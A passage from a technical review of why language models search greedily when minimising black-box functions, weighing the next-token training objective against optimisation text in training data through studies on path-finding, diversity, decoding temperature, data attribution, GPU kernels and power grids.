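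The results also cover a limited range of models. The work on numerical optimisation by Guo, Abbasloo, Ben Amor and their colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. The newest evidence comes from Chan and Mora Jimenez, who queried DeepSeek-V4-Pro in July and early August 2026. They tested its sensitivity to scores but did not compare its moves with a slope. A stronger model with a long reasoning budget could well estimate slopes properly, since the arithmetic is easy. These experiments do not show whether any current frontier model does so without being told to.

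## The case that next-token training makes search greedy

Exploration costs a trial now and pays off later, if at all. Suppose the best value so far is 10 and two trials remain. A small step from the best point always lowers the value by 1. A trial in an unvisited region has a 30% chance of landing on the edge of a deep valley, where the value is 9.5, and one more trial would then reach the bottom, where it is 4. Two small steps finish at 8. Exploring first finishes at 4 if the valley is there, and at 9 if it isn't, because one trial is left for a small step. The average is

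$$0.3\times 4+0.7\times 9=7.5,$$

so exploring is the better choice. After only one trial, though, it looks worse, with an average best value of 9.85 against 9.

A model can learn to use trials to gather information if its training score depends on where the search ends. Next-token training scores each token instead. When a training text records a search, the model's loss on each coordinate depends on the probability it gave that coordinate, not on whether the point later proved useful. So pretraining alone doesn't reward a model for using a trial to gather information. Reinforcement learning in post-training can score whole attempts, so the argument holds only if habits from pretraining survive that stage.

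This view could also explain the straight paths in the fifty-trial runs. The history in the prompt is a list of numbers, and evenly spaced numbers are easy to continue. After 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the obvious next entry is 0.56. A model that continued its own history this way would take short steps along a line.

No experiment has compared training objectives on black-box search. The evidence comes from small puzzles that require planning.

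### Choosing an arm of a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task that is easy to solve from one end and hard from the other. The graph is a star with several arms from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the tip of one arm. If the arms are 7→12→30→41 and 7→55→8→63, the prompt lists the six connections in random order, then the centre, 7, and the goal, 63. The answer is 7, 55, 8, 63. This path is trivial to find backwards from the goal, since only 8 leads to 63, only 55 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 55.

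In ordinary training, called teacher-forcing, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. When it predicts 8, the model already has 55, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 55 and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

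The cheat works for every step except the one that leaves the centre, where the model has to choose an arm. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn the backwards method only from that one token. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little. The method is a chain of look-ups, so one wrong look-up gives a wrong answer, which doesn't show how close the model came.

They trained models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained model, as percentages of correct answers:

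| Graph | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Earlier answer tokens hidden | Answer written backwards | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 50.4 |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 18.9 |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 4.5 |

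With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A small Transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, failed in the same way. GPT-2 Large had learned the cheat almost perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan placed it on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end more than 99% of the time on all but the 20-arm graphs.

Teacherless training hides the earlier answer tokens, which forces the model to predict the whole path from the graph alone. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs with short arms, but it failed completely on the hardest ones, and models trained from scratch nearly always failed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that the method did not work consistently.

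The column for answers written backwards shows that changing only the order of the answer made the task easy. Those models had the same objective and still saw the correct earlier tokens, so next-token training alone doesn't explain the failure. The failure comes from combining that objective with text that puts a decision before the reasons for it.

In records of good searches, too, an exploratory trial comes before the discovery that justifies it. A model can learn to predict the later trials from a discovery already in the record, but the exploratory trial itself looks arbitrary.

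But the star task does not produce greedy search. A model that can't identify the correct arm spreads its choices across all of them. By analogy, a model that never learned why people explore should explore haphazardly, not stay near its best point. The star task's prompt also contains everything needed for the first step. In black-box search, the prompt has no information about unvisited regions, so looking ahead means weighing up what a trial there might reveal.

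Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they do not know whether the failure affects ordinary text. They expect that a model whose pretraining data includes step-by-step examples of path-finding might solve the task.

### Producing something new

Lack of variety is closer to lack of exploration. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained models on four small tasks with many valid answers:

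- *Sibling discovery.* A hidden family tree has five parents with 500 children each. The model must name two siblings and then their parent.
- *Triangle discovery.* In a network of 999 points, the model must name three points that all have links to one another. It knows the links only from its training examples.
- *Circle construction.* The model must write a scrambled list of links that join nine points into a closed loop.
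- *Line construction.* This is the same task with an open chain in place of the loop.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, not in the training data, and different from the model's other outputs. A model that repeats one correct answer scores close to zero.

The sibling discovery task, in which a model names two children and then their parent, shows how ordinary training could make this harder. The natural method is to pick a parent internally and then name two of its children, which requires learning which child belongs to which parent, or about 2,500 facts. But because the parent comes last in the text, the model can work it out from the two children already visible, and it gets no practice in choosing a parent first. It has to learn to predict the second child directly from the first, which means learning every pair of siblings separately, or roughly 1.25 million ordered pairs,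 from a training set of 50,000 examples.

Multi-token training makes the model predict several future tokens at once, which makes the cheat harder to use. Nagarajan and colleagues added the teacherless objective to the next-token objective when training Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights. Its score rose on all four tasks and was nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks. They had chosen the learning rate to suit next-token training, so poor tuning does not explain the gap. Both versions generated their answers one token at a time, so the difference came from training.

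They also tested a diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over many rounds. With 90 million weights, it scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of about the same size. At that size, the teacherless objective helped much less or not at all.

The next-token models usually lost points by copying training examples. In black-box search, a model can't copy the answer to a function it has never seen, but it might similarly fall back on a familiar routine.

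Variety in these tasks is different from exploration in black-box search, where the model sees its whole history and can deliberately search elsewhere. The researchers drew every output separately, so the model could not see what it had already produced. The advantage of multi-token training may also shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and colleagues expect this, and present their finding as a need for more data. In their tests on summarising news articles, the larger multi-token models produced slightly more varied summaries on one dataset, but the effect was not always visible on the other.

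These experiments make it plausible that next-token training limits both a model's ability to plan and the variety of its output, but they do not support Redko and colleagues' particular argument.

### What the loss actually favours

A small calculation tests the claim by Redko and colleagues that training rewards a model for predicting "the single most likely next token". Suppose that, at some point in a search, 60% of comparable training texts refine locally, 30% sample widely and 10% do something else. Call these frequencies $p_i$ and the model's probabilities $q_i$. The average loss, known as cross-entropy, is

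$$L(q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i+\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the texts, so the model can't change it. The second sum is never negative and equals zero only when $q_i=p_i$ for every option. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the actual frequencies. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat:

| Prediction | Refine locally | Sample widely | Something else | Loss in nats |
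|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the texts | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 |
| Treats all three as equally likely | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 |
| Nearly certain | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.76 |

A model that gives the most likely option a probability of 90% has a higher loss than one that gives every option the same probability. As the 90% rises towards 100%, the loss grows without limit, because 40% of the texts contain a different option, to which the model gives almost no probability.

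The published argument would fit an objective that gave a point only for each correct guess. Always guessing "refine locally" would then be right 60% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the frequencies would be right only 46% of the time ($0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2$), so a model should ignore the minority options. But language models train on cross-entropy, which rewards them for giving those options probabilities that match their frequencies.

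A strategy takes many tokens to write, but this does not change the result. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A perfect next-token predictor would therefore reproduce whole searches, including broad ones, in the proportions found in its training texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, but point out that it shows only what a next-token model can represent, not whether training will produce such a model.

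The same probabilities have even been used to argue that language models balance exploration and exploitation. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) describe the next-token distribution as an acquisition policy, by analogy with the formula that picks the next trial in Bayesian optimisation. They had a language model tune a ten-parameter simulation of anal cancer. Without constraints on the parameters, it reached a much lower median error in 16 evaluations than a Bayesian method did in 110. But the prompt explained what each parameter meant and which way it moved the results, so the model had far more information than it would in a black-box problem. The researchers did not test whether the model balanced exploration and exploitation.

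### Greedy decoding and greedy search

The loss shapes the probabilities, but the text also depends on the decoding. If the choice of strategy came down to one token, greedy decoding would take "refine locally" from 60% to 100%. Most users sample instead, often at a reduced temperature $T$, which changes the probabilities to

$$q_i^{(T)}=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.1, which Redko and colleagues used for writing code in the other half of their paper, the 60% option would reach 99.9%. The temperature, which is set separately from training, can therefore make an accurate model choose the same option almost every time.

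Greedy decoding can still produce a search that explores. If the most probable reply to a prompt is a coarse grid, a model with greedy decoding always writes the grid. GPT-4 chose grids when Abbasloo's prompt told it to explore. Many Bayesian optimisers are also deterministic. They always take the point with the highest score, and they explore because the score includes uncertainty. Conversely, a model that samples at a high temperature can make a different small move on every run and never get far from its best point.

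Nagarajan and colleagues found that a model can produce varied, valid answers even with greedy decoding if the randomness comes from the prompt. They put a meaningless string of random letters before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. Without the strings, the Gemma models scored close to zero, even when the researchers sampled at a higher temperature.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu and colleagues, 2026), which Redko and colleagues cite, gives similar evidence. It found that language models are bad at producing random numbers by themselves but can reliably turn external random seeds into draws from a requested distribution. A model might therefore explore too little partly because it can't generate the randomness it needs, even if it knows what a broad search looks like.

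Decoding can also favour local refinement when most of the training texts describe wide sampling, because local proposals tend to share their first digits and wide ones don't. Suppose the best point so far has $x=0.52$, and 30% of comparable texts propose a nearby point while 70% sample widely. Nearly all the local proposals have 5 as their first decimal, while the wide ones are spread evenly over the ten digits. The digit 5 has a probability of about $0.3+0.07=0.37$, and every other digit has about 0.07. Greedy decoding always picks 5, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks it about 76% of the time.

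This effect would be weaker in a model that first chooses a strategy in its reasoning, because the digits would then follow from that strategy. The effect depends as much on the training texts and the sampling temperature as on the next-token objective.

### Replies in defence of the objective

A defender can drop the claim about the single most likely token and argue instead that real models have limited capacity, so they never match the frequencies exactly. But limited capacity alone would lead a model to spread its probability across tokens, not concentrate it on one. Cross-entropy loss is highest when a model gives very low probability to a token that occurs, so a model that can't tell what comes next does best by spreading its probability.

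Capacity matters more if some strategies are harder to predict than others. A model can predict a local refinement by copying the best point and changing the last digit or two. To predict a step of Bayesian optimisation, it has to fit a statistical model to all the earlier values and find the point with the highest score. A model with limited capacity would therefore concentrate its probability on a few tokens when predicting local refinements and spread it over many when predicting Bayesian steps. Low-temperature decoding would favour the concentrated predictions, as in the example with the digit 5.

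*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader reason to expect uneven skill of this kind. It explains language models' strengths and errors by the problem they are trained to solve, which consists of the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that next-word predictors can decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, even imperfectly. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's summary of the argument, a model's success at a planning task must depend heavily on how often the task appeared in pretraining. That would help explain why models carry out some search methods better than others, but this explanation depends on the content of the training text as well as the objective.

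Another reply is that errors build up. With a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. During training the model always sees correct earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own mistakes, which can lead to more.

Accumulated errors are a weak explanation for staying near the best point, because they should scatter the proposals. In black-box search, a program also evaluates every point and puts the true value into the next prompt, so a poor proposal wastes a trial but doesn't corrupt the record. Accumulated errors weren't the problem in the star task either. Once Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the first step, accuracy barely fell, even on very long arms.

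The remaining reply is that next-token training teaches a model to imitate searches without rewarding it for their results. The model may then explore about as often as people do in similar texts, with no pressure to explore more when that would help. This fits the results on the Physical problems, where the models searched narrowly even though good solutions were isolated.

However, imitation does not in itself favour narrow search. A model that imitates optimisers that explore widely will also explore, and researchers can check this by training models on the records of classical optimisers. Continuing the pattern in the prompt does not explain narrow search either, because in the probe with ten random points it would have produced an eleventh random point. The models had instead learned to work from the lowest value, which the next-token objective alone does not explain.

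The same models spread their proposals widely in the tree search runs, so next-token training can at most have helped to set their default behaviour.

### The word "gradient"

The next-token objective could help explain why models explore so little, because it doesn't credit a choice for its later results and it makes some strategies hard to learn. It does not explain why models use the word "gradient", since a model that stays near its best point could just as well describe its search as hill climbing or trial and error.

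Suppose we replaced every mention of gradient descent in the training data with "hill climbing". The loss formula and any difficulty the model has in planning ahead would stay the same, but the trained model would write "hill climbing", because that phrase would appear alongside small improving steps in its training data. Switching to multi-token or diffusion training on the original text would not remove the word "gradient", since it would be just as common in the data. Whatever the objective contributes to the search, the vocabulary has to come from the training data or from later training.

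## The case that optimisation code and text supply the strategy

Training data can supply the strategy of gradient descent as well as the word "gradient". Gradient descent appears in calculus courses, in nearly every introduction to machine learning, and in the programs that train neural networks. The data probably contains much less about other ways of minimising a function. On this view, a model asked for a minimum continues as these texts usually do, by mentioning the gradient and taking a small step from a good point.

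The text might supply any of three things:

- the vocabulary, such as the word "gradient"
- the procedure, meaning the ability to estimate a slope and take a step of a sensible size
- the default, meaning the tendency to pick that procedure when the prompt doesn't name one

A model can have the vocabulary of gradient descent, the ability to carry it out, or a tendency to use it by default without having all three. The published reasoning excerpts mention gradient descent but contain no calculated slope, so they show the model using the vocabulary but not carrying out the procedure. When Guo and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to carry out gradient descent, it roughly managed the procedure, but their test did not show what it would have done without that instruction.

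### Which texts resemble the prompt

The black-box prompt that Redko and colleagues used resembles machine-learning text. It lists earlier attempts under the headings "step", "x", "y" and "loss". Neural network training logs also usually have "step" and "loss" as headings, and nearly all the training runs they record use some form of gradient descent. If a model was trained on many of these logs, the headings alone could lead it to mention gradients, regardless of the numbers in the prompt.

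Most of this material teaches little arithmetic, however. In PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, one command calculates the gradient and another updates the weights. A PyTorch program shows the names of these commands but not the numbers they compute. Programs like this can teach a model to associate minimising a loss with the word "gradient", but the model needs textbooks and tutorials with worked examples to learn the procedure.

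The default depends on which methods appear in texts that resemble the prompt, so the overall popularity of gradient descent can mislead. Suppose that 90% of optimisation texts use gradient descent and 10% use Bayesian optimisation. Suppose also that the phrase "black-box function" appears in 1% of the gradient descent texts and 30% of the Bayesian ones. Among texts that contain the phrase, the share that use gradient descent is

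$$\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.30}=\frac{0.009}{0.039}\approx 23\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but their direction is probably right, because people mostly say "black box" when they have no gradient. The prompt opened with that phrase, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training data might well have named Bayesian optimisation. The words "loss" and "step" make gradient descent more likely, and nobody knows which association is stronger.

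The claim that gradient descent dominates the training data rests on general knowledge about what people teach and publish. Counting how often each optimisation method appears in a training corpus would help test it, but none of the studies discussed here does this. Redko and colleagues give counts from The Stack, a public collection of source code, but only for GPU programming languages.

### Tracing behaviour to the training data

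Influence functions estimate how much a training document contributed to a particular output. They use the gradients of the model's loss to approximate how the probability of the output would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model without the document would measure its contribution more directly, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much compute.

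*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and about 5 million of their pretraining documents. It compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematics problem, one of which was finding the slope of a line through two points. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same kind, even though the numbers differed. The most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code, but seldom contained the answer. Code was over-represented among them. For factual questions, the influential documents changed from question to question and often contained the answer.

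This is good evidence that models learn procedures from text, and estimating slopes from past trials requires almost exactly the calculation in the slope problems. But those problems specified what to calculate, so they do not show why a model would use slopes when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Another approach compares a model's predictions with the frequencies in its training data. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and a public training corpus. For a string of tokens $x_{1:k}$ that occurs in the corpus, the empirical next-token distribution is

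$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})=\frac{\text{count}(x_{1:k+1})}{\text{count}(x_{1:k})}.$$

If "gradient" occurred 1,000 times and "descent" came next 600 times, "descent" would have a probability of 0.6. These frequencies are what the next-token objective pushes a model towards. Izzo measured how far the model's probabilities $q$ were from them with the total variation distance,

$$\frac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|,$$

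which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

For 20% of the test strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is an almost perfect match. Izzo deliberately included many strings that occur often, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. The best matches were mostly templates and standard pieces of code that always continue the same way.

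Models did much worse on common strings with many possible continuations. A fragment of Java code that declares a text variable occurs 14,151 times in the corpus, followed by many different tokens, and the largest model's distance for it was 0.79. Among frequent strings, the variety of continuations correlated strongly with the distance (+0.81 for the largest model). In the four such examples that Izzo prints, the model's probabilities were even more spread out than the corpus frequencies. Longer strings with varied continuations gave closer matches.

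A request to minimise a function also has many possible continuations. If Izzo's result carries over to such requests, a model would give the less common methods too much probability. A majority for gradient descent in the data would then make a model propose it nearly every time only if something else, such as low-temperature decoding or post-training, strengthened that majority.

Izzo also compared models trained on the same corpus with the same design, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. At the larger sizes in this comparison, the models were closer to one another than to the corpus. They therefore differed from the corpus in a consistent way, so the frequencies in the data do not fully determine what a model writes.

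The method works only for strings that occur in the training data, and a prompt with ten random points and their losses almost certainly does not. Most of Izzo's strings with varied continuations were also short, and the two largest Pythia models had incorrectly specified starting weights. Still, Izzo's index can search the whole corpus quickly, so the same tools could count which method follows phrases such as "minimise this black-box function".

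### Training with and without code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, measured the effect of code by training 64 models with different amounts of it. Most had 470 million weights, and some had 2.8 billion. The baseline was trained on 400 billion tokens of text without code. Another model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of mostly text with 10% code. Its score on tests of reasoning in ordinary language was 8.8% higher than the baseline's in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 50 to 54.4.

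More code did not always improve reasoning. In a separate series of models trained on 200 billion tokens each, those trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning than those trained on no code, but those trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the no-code models. The quality of the code also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the web code in a code-only model's training data with Python problems that a program had generated and formally verified, scores rose by 9% on reasoning and 44.9% on programming tests.

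These experiments show that code in the training data affects what a model does on tasks that contain no code, so optimisation routines could plausibly affect a search conducted in ordinary language. But the tests covered knowledge, reasoning, programming and the quality of open-ended answers, and none of them asked a model to minimise a function. Better reasoning could lead a model to use gradient descent more often, or it could equally lead the model to explore.

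The baseline would also be a poor control for testing search strategy. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and StackExchange from its data but kept research papers, books and Wikipedia, which explain gradient descent at length. A model trained on that text could use the word "gradient" without having seen any optimisation code. To test whether optimisation text causes the behaviour, researchers would need to filter documents by subject, not by whether they are code.

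### Common and rare programming languages

In the other half of their paper, Redko and colleagues asked models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, in two languages. CUDA, made by Nvidia, is common in public code, while TVM IR, a compiler's internal language, is about a hundred times rarer. Over five rounds, the model wrote a kernel, received any error messages and the results of correctness and speed tests, and tried again.

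There were 100 problems at each of two difficulty levels, and each problem came with ordinary and with unusually small inputs. These are the percentages of correct kernels, averaged over the four combinations:

| Model | CUDA, round 1 | CUDA, round 5 | TVM IR, round 1 | TVM IR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 | 53 | 47 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11 | 20 | 56 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47 | 64 | 65 | 50 |

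Correctness rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons for CUDA and fell in all 12 for TVM IR. Redko and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models can use feedback in a familiar language, but that feedback destabilises them in an unfamiliar one.

The different starting points may also explain some of the decline. For CUDA, the model had to translate a program from PyTorch. For TVM IR, it had to speed up a program that was already correct. Redko and colleagues think the decline is more telling because the models began with this advantage. But a model can easily break a correct program, while a model given a broken one can only fix it or leave it broken, so some of the decline could occur in any language. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the result to familiarity alone because the tasks differ, and that they do not know what the models' training data contained.

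Familiarity with CUDA also did not always lead to faster programs. With small inputs, at most 2% of the CUDA kernels were both correct and faster than the standard compiler's version, compared with about half of the TVM IR kernels in the first round.

Redko and colleagues also checked whether the models were less sure of themselves in TVM IR. They had two models write seven operations in six languages and measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each token,

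$$h_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability. For gpt-oss-120b, the mean was 0.058 in CUDA and 0.099 in TVM IR. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was 0.101 and 0.160. TVM IR had the higher entropy for all seven operations in both models.

The difference is consistent but small in absolute terms. If there were only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.058 would correspond to a split of about 99% to 1%, and 0.099 to about 98% to 2%. The measurement supports the idea that the models know TVM IR less well, but Redko and colleagues say it does not identify the source of the difference. Less predictable syntax could produce the same gap even if both languages were equally common in the training data.

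### Default numbers in kernels

In the kernel experiments, the models also kept to a default when the task gave them a reason to change it. A kernel contains settings, such as the number of elements it processes at once, and the best values depend on the size of the input. Redko and colleagues asked two models for kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes, and generated 20 kernels for every combination of size, wording and temperature. The models kept returning to the same few settings. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Telling the models to pay attention to the size, or raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8, barely changed the pattern. The fixed choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been.

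Common settings in published code are the obvious source of these numbers. If a model can learn from text a default block size that it uses for any input, it might also learn a default search method that it uses for any function. But a block size is a single number to recall, while local refinement requires the model to read a list of results, find the best one and choose a new point near it.

In a further test, Redko and colleagues kept the kernel code fixed and had models search only for good settings. The models tried a much narrower range of values than TPE, a standard method that builds a statistical model of good and bad settings, and TPE found faster kernels. The models had plenty of background knowledge in this field, so their narrow search can't be accounted for by an explanation that applies only to unknown functions.

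Redko and colleagues also formalise the role of background knowledge. They consider the entropy of the model's distribution over possible solutions, $H(q_k)$, and argue that the fixed weights set a minimum, $H_\theta$, below which feedback cannot reduce it. They expect this minimum to be high when the training data contain little about the kind of solution required, which would lead to scattered attempts in a rare language such as TVM IR.

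It would also lead to scattered attempts on an unknown function, because the training data do not include the location of its minimum. But the models' proposals were mostly narrow, so the knowledge behind them must be about how to search, not where the minimum is. This fits the later version of Redko and colleagues' explanation, which refers to knowledge of optimisation as a subject, better than it fits their formula.

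### Textbook problems and unfamiliar ones

If models rely on methods from their training data, they should do better on problems with a well-known method. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Unlike in the black-box experiments, they gave the models the full formula.

Their most familiar problem comes from wireless communication. A transmitter has a power budget to divide among $K$ channels, each with a noise level $f_i$, and wants to send as much information as possible. The standard solution is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. Each channel receives

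$$x_i=\max(\mu-f_i,\,0),$$

where the water level $\mu$ is chosen to use up the budget. With noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 and a budget of 5, the level is 4, so the channels receive 3, 2 and 0.

The less familiar problem was to find the point closest to a given target among those that met several randomly generated conditions. Standard software can solve it, but Guo and Bereyhi thought these instances were unlikely to match anything the models had memorised. They used 30 random instances for each problem size and counted an answer as valid if it had the right format and number of values and met all the conditions.

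Given five attempts at water-filling with 200 channels, Gemini gave valid answers more than 90% of the time. With one attempt, validity stayed above 50% up to about 170 channels. On the projection problem, when answers had to satisfy an equation to within 0.001, validity with five attempts fell from 93.3% with 30 variables to 13.3% with 60. Guo and Bereyhi think the known structure of water-filling helped.

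Arithmetic errors could explain much of this gap, though. In water-filling, a model can leave a little of the budget unused and still give a valid answer. In the projection problem, a weighted sum of all the variables must equal a target almost exactly, and an error in either direction makes the answer invalid. When Gemini satisfied the conditions, its answers were frequently close to optimal, so it often had the right approach but could not calculate precisely enough. Guo and Bereyhi tested only Gemini on the projection problem.

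The prompt for water-filling also included part of the solution, with an example showing that more balanced levels tend to give a higher total. A third problem, maximising the information sent per unit of power, also has a textbook method, which solves a series of water-filling problems. Both models did worse on this problem than on plain water-filling, so a well-known method is not enough to make a problem easy.

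Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about memory in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, a study of electricity grids. They asked models to choose generator outputs and voltages that would meet demand at the lowest cost. They tested six open models with 8 billion or about 32 billion weights, all well behind today's best, on grids with up to 118 connection points. The models met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, regardless of size or whether they had been trained to reason at length.

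The models almost always kept generator outputs and voltages within their permitted ranges, but they seldom satisfied the equations that balance the power flowing in and out of each point. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, satisfied them at only 0.4% of the points on the smallest grid. These equations made up about 40% of the constraints, so a model could score close to 60% by writing plausible numbers without solving anything. In the example Bernier and colleagues print, voltages may range from 0.9 to 1.1, so any value near 1 is acceptable.

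Bernier and colleagues call this "Result Guessing" and argue that the models recognise a familiar kind of grid and produce numbers that look like a solution. As evidence, they report that models given extra training on intact grids made larger errors when one line was disconnected. But this shows that the models depended on the examples in that extra training, not on pretraining text. The models without extra training were also given solved examples in their prompts, so they could have copied plausible values from those.

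### Does any training text look like the task?

Code that runs gradient descent seldom looks like a list of trials followed by a request for another guess. The closest match is probably a tutorial that prints its progress. Minimising $x^2$ from a starting point of 1 with a step size of 0.1 gives:

| Step | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.262 |

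Training data does include printed output of this kind. Jupyter notebooks, which store a program together with its results, are common in it, and Aryabumi and colleagues included them in some of their training mixtures. A model that continued such a table would take short steps in a consistent direction, as the models did in the fifty-trial runs.

But in this table the latest point is always the best one, so a model could learn to continue from the latest point and still predict every row correctly. In the probe with ten random points, the models continued from the best point instead, so printed runs of gradient descent are probably not the only source of this behaviour. A better candidate is text that records the best result so far, such as hill-climbing code, advice on tuning a program by hand, or logs from tools that choose a model's settings. Much of this text has nothing to do with gradients,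 so if it is the source, the models would have learned the search method from one kind of text and the word "gradient" from another.

A defender of the training-data explanation can reply that the training text need not match the format of the task. Ruis and colleagues found that documents explaining a method influence answers to problems with different numbers. A model could likewise learn from a textbook to improve a good solution in small steps, and apply this to a list of trials unlike any it has seen. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any text about improving something could then be the source.

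### Why asking for Bayesian optimisation changed nothing

The training data also cover Bayesian optimisation, but when the models were given an added instruction to use it, they still proposed points near the best point. If their strategy came from text, naming a different strategy should have made them draw on different text.

One reply is that a language model can learn the name and purpose of Bayesian optimisation from code that uses it, but not how to carry it out. Such code usually calls a library, which fits a statistical model and returns the next point without showing the calculation. The calculation also takes much more arithmetic than a small move from the best point. With $n$ past trials, the usual approach needs roughly $n^3/6$ multiplications just to prepare the statistical model, or about 170 for 10 trials and 21,000 for 50.

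This explains why a model would not do Bayesian optimisation properly, but not why it didn't attempt a rough version, such as trying a point in a large untested area. Naming a method in one line may be a weaker instruction than Abbasloo's explicit request to explore, which led GPT-4 to propose grids.

The published excerpts from the Bayesian prompt, which named a method that normally doesn't use gradients, still mention them. If that is typical, the models associate minimising with gradients strongly enough to mention them even when the prompt names an alternative. This favours the training data as the source of the word. The models' proposals didn't change either, but they would also have stayed the same if the models search locally for a reason unrelated to what they have read about gradients.

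### Whether familiarity says anything about the search

The experiments on kernels, wireless channels and electricity grids all compare more familiar problems with less familiar ones. A model may do better on a familiar problem because it has memorised what good solutions look like. It has no memorised solution for an unknown function, so these comparisons provide little evidence about where its search strategy came from.

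The Gemini reasoning that Guo and Bereyhi print is more useful here because it shows which method the model picked. On a version of the water-filling problem, Gemini worked out the common level and the amount for each channel without using the name "water-filling". On the projection problem, it derived the form of the solution with Lagrange multipliers, a textbook technique for handling constraints. Gemini did not use gradient descent in either of these summaries, but they were selected, and one breaks off before the calculation is finished.

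So a request to optimise does not always lead a model to gradient descent. When the prompt contained a formula and constraints, Gemini used the methods that textbooks recommend for such problems, and it could use one without naming it. If the default method comes from text, it probably varies with the kind of problem. The textbook default for a black box would then be a method that needs no gradient, but the models in the black-box experiments said they were using a different kind of method.

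## What models trained on the records of optimisers show

Researchers have trained sequence models on records of past searches, usually to get one fast model that can replace several slower optimisers. These models are the closest existing test of whether the objective or the training data is responsible. They learn by predicting the next token or action, much as a language model does, but the researchers choose which searches they learn from. If training on this objective made search greedy by itself, all of these models should be greedy, whatever their training data.

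### How a search becomes a sequence

Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, introduced OptFormer, a model that learns from text records of hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings for a training run. Each record starts with a header that describes the problem and lists the settings with their ranges. The trials follow in order. One example in the paper has two settings, a learning rate and a choice of training method, and two trials:

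| | Learning rate | Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, original | 0.0021238 | SGD | 0.695 |
| Trial 1, as tokens | 831 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial 2, original | 0.0003829 | Adam | 0.716 |
| Trial 2, as tokens | 645 | 1 | 999 |

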